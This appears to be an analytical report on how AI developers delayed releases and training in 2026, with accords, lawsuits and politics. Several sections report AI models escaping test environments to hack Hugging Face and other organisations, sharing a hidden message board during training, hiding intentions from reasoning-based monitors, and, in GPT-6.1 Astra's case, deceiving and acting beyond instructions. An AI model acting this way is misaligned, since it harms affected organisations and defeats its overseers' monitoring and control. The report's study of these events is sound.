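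Rivals got close in less than seven months. In August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so this doesn't prove that Astra had caught up with Mythos. But if Anthropic had held Mythos back for a year, someone else would probably have sold the same abilities.

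The US government also began to take an interest in releases. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, customer by customer, over security concerns. Such interest is to be expected given the military value of AI. The administration wanted a say in who could use the model, but did not ask OpenAI to stop building stronger ones.

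### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI models escaped from the sealed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI discovered only after the break-in that models had been sharing what amounted to a message board during months of training.

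Here a visible warning led to restraint, as such warnings should. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the incident and to early test results for Astra, which was not involved in it. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*.

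Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the pause involved substantial engineering work, significant costs and delays to frontier research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also adopted a standing rule for future runs. Automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Most safety rules, by contrast, let work continue until someone proves there is a problem.

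The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this text doesn't always reflect what the model is doing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that text.

OpenAI slowed down only after the incident became public, though its employees had predicted trouble. In September the New York Times reported that executives had brushed aside internal safety concerns months before the models began to hack outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

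Rivals did not copy the pause. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 10 September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. That month, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident "had happened to them".

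OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the pause. It had required that its safeguards keep criminals from using the model for serious attacks, and that they quickly detect and contain the model if it took harmful actions by itself. OpenAI applied the second requirement to its own research as well as to the public release.

So the warning led to a few weeks of restraint and a lasting increase in monitoring. By November OpenAI was monitoring every internal use where a model had access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Better monitoring makes the next model less dangerous but also makes the company more confident about building it. A series of small accidents, each followed by a fix, could therefore leave developers less inclined to stop. The damage in July was slight, so the episode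 is weak evidence of how anyone would react to a disaster.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't. The model fell short of the company's standard, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. That independence would have been a selling point, but it also made the model's faults more serious.

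This is the best example of a developer studying a capable model and holding it back because of what the tests showed. Nobody could have run those tests on GPT-4, because it could hardly carry out its instructions, let alone exceed them. But OpenAI responded to the tests with a repair and a replacement. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, as TMTPost's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机* notes. OpenAI had planned an October release, so customers waited between two and a half and seven extra weeks, depending on the intended date.

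Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that on a test of professional work, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was already available, so buyers who wanted something newer than GPT-6 Astra had another supplier.

Waiting was also easier for OpenAI because it was still selling GPT-6 Astra. Existing customers lost nothing from the shelving, and OpenAI gave up only what it would have earned from the improvement. Useful products seem to make short delays easier, as predicted in the table, but there is no sign that they reduce demand for better ones. OpenAI kept launching smaller models throughout the autumn, and in October one of its unreleased models produced hundreds of new results in mathematics.

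### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a network learns from text and other data. He said Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

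Amodei announced several measures at once. The six-week delay applies to training Anthropic's next model, although Johnson (2026) opens *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* by saying that the company is pausing the release of its latest one. Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The limit on employees may slow research the most, since a developer can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

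Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That reasonably describes the commercial risk. If Anthropic were three months ahead and everyone else kept going, a complete six-week halt would use up half its lead.

The effect on dangerous capabilities is much smaller. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, a 42-day delay postpones them by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of that time. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay. If methods improve threefold each year, six weeks of research makes a training run about 13% more efficient, so the run that starts in January will be better than the one that would have started in November. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for research would delay dangerous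 capabilities more, because the wait would recur.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic was sacrificing anything. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have moved its chips to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would invite a whistleblower. The doubt resembles the one about OpenAI in 2023, but Anthropic has made a specific commitment that outsiders can check. Staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company and may be able to confirm what it is training.

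Anthropic was still willing to slow down, but money may have limited how much. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The company's shares began trading on 19 November after a record sale that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The training delay became public 11 days later. Altman said that OpenAI would put off its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though OpenAI was reportedly also looking for at least $30 billion from private investors.

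Companies went from no delays in 2023 to several in 2026 even as they earned more, so at this scale fear has influenced them more than revenue. A company with $81 billion in new money can also survive a six-week delay more easily than a startup can. But none of the measures required anyone to give up a large part of their expected profits. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does, but notes that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no choice.

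### Delayed release, delayed training and a lasting ceiling

These measures restrain AI development to very different degrees. A company that delays a release still has the stronger model and can use it in its own research. If it delays training instead, the stronger model doesn't exist yet, although the methods for building it may still improve. Under a lasting ceiling, nobody would build it until some condition was met, such as proof that people could control it.

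| Case | What the company withheld | For how long | Cost | Did rivals fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Nothing | No time | None | There was no gap |
| Claude Mythos Preview | General release | About two months | Some sales | OpenAI came close by August |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Engineering work and slower research | Anthropic didn't pause |
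| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of one model | Two and a half to seven weeks, until its replacement | A finished model and some sales | Anthropic had a strong model on sale |
| Anthropic's next model | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Part of its lead | Too early to say |

Companies have therefore delayed both releases and training. Nobody has adopted a lasting limit on general capabilities, and no company in the table has said that it has built everything it intends to. Among models on the market, the closest example to such a limit is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking ability Moonshot tried to restrict, mostly without success.

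The delays also came while progress was accelerating. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before during the months in which companies showed the most restraint. At double speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would be back on its old schedule six weeks after resuming. To keep AI at its early 2026 level, companies would have had to do far more than they did.

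According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to how far their systems can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and that a shared rule could prevent this. But the proposal doesn't specify where the limits would be or how a developer would show that it was safe to pass one. The limits would also rise over time, so development could stop at one of them, but the proposal wouldn't require it to.

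### Letters, polls and accords

Outside the companies, calls to stop went from the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter to the ban demanded in the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until someone had proved it safe and controllable, or should never exist, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute was campaigning for the ban, and people who answer a poll give up nothing by asking for caution, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by the wording of the question.

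People inside the companies asked for less, but their support was new. None of the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had signed the 2023 letter. In July 2026, employees of all three companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which said that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). OpenAI responded that the world might need to slow AI down "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

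When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators as well, according to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) recounts that Musk also backed the call, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and the White House resisted it. Goertzel's title suggests that he expected little to come of it.

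Goertzel and Joel Pitt had earlier doubted that governments would regulate AGI before an "AGI Sputnik". The summer of 2026 was a fair test of that idea. AI had begun to solve famous problems and to break into companies, and the government noticed. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control over frontier models. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor checks it again, and a board committee oversees everyone. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers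 limits how capable a model may be, so a company could satisfy them all and still build a superintelligence.

Outside checks have nevertheless become more common. Anthropic has outside evaluators, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that began in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot's rules cover secure on-site workspace, disputes over access, conflicts of interest and the publication of findings. More capable AI has encouraged outside checks mainly by frightening people. It has also helped with the checking itself, through automated monitoring. So far it has made companies' own promises easier to check, but nobody has tried to use it to verify a treaty.

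Governments have agreed on even less with each other. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the United States and China took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China, in its account of the talks, said AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

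A hotline is useful to two countries that both intend to keep developing AI, because it makes an accident less likely to start a war. During a halt, they could also use it to ask about suspected violations. The talks are therefore compatible with either course, and are a smaller step than the inspections Scher and colleagues describe.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that the agreement contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so countries and companies outside the agreement own most of the computing power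 that a limit would have to cover.

Even talking about a slowdown carried a legal risk. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

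Both could be right, because each company can shelve its own model without asking anyone, as OpenAI did ten days after the suit. But antitrust law exists to prevent rivals from jointly holding back a better product, as they would by agreeing to train more slowly. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without a law or clear guidance, companies have most reason to avoid the kind of restraint that requires coordination.

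### Dependence, lobbying and military value

There is little evidence on whether dependence on AI makes people resist a stop, because every act of restraint so far has withheld something customers didn't have yet rather than taken away a model they already used at work. The subscribers' lawsuit suggests that some customers would object even to slower improvement, but a few plaintiffs aren't a representative sample of users.

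Voters have so far moved the other way. A broad backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence helped define the November midterm elections, Johnson writes, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a top priority. The security incidents had already led members of Congress to propose an AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. People can use a technology every day and still want the government to restrain it, as they do with cars, but they might feel differently if the government told them to stop using it.

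The effect of lobbying is harder to judge. The White House accord is roughly what one would expect if companies had enough influence to avoid regulation. Trump said they should police themselves, and his adviser David Sacks praised them for "accepting responsibility". But some companies asked for more regulation than they got. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and two months later he proposed a law that would let the government block his own company's products. He may be sincere, or the law may suit a company that already meets most of the requirements. Either way, AI companies have not all lobbied in the same direction, and the administration's wish to lead the world in AI might have produced a weak accord without any lobbying.

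Military value has had much the effect predicted in the table. The government asked OpenAI to control who received GPT-5.6, and both countries discussed keeping people involved in military decisions, but neither offered to stop building stronger models. An AI system that can break into well-defended computers is valuable to a government but frightening if a rival has it. A government that sees it this way has a reason to guard the weights and restrict exports, which slows other countries more than its own.

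Rising capabilities may also not be the main reason American companies became more cautious in autumn 2026. In a reply to StanislavKrym, a commenter suggested that Anthropic had become less worried about China. American companies had made it harder for Chinese developers to train on their models' answers, and their own progress was accelerating. This agrees with Parekh's estimate that the American lead had grown, and with the game theory, in which a clear leader can be careful without losing its lead. The commenter could be right even if fear also played a part, since a frightened company still needs enough of a lead to slow down. To the extent that he is right, the restraint of 2026 depended on the lead as well as the danger, and a strong Chinese release could end that restraint even as the models became more dangerous.
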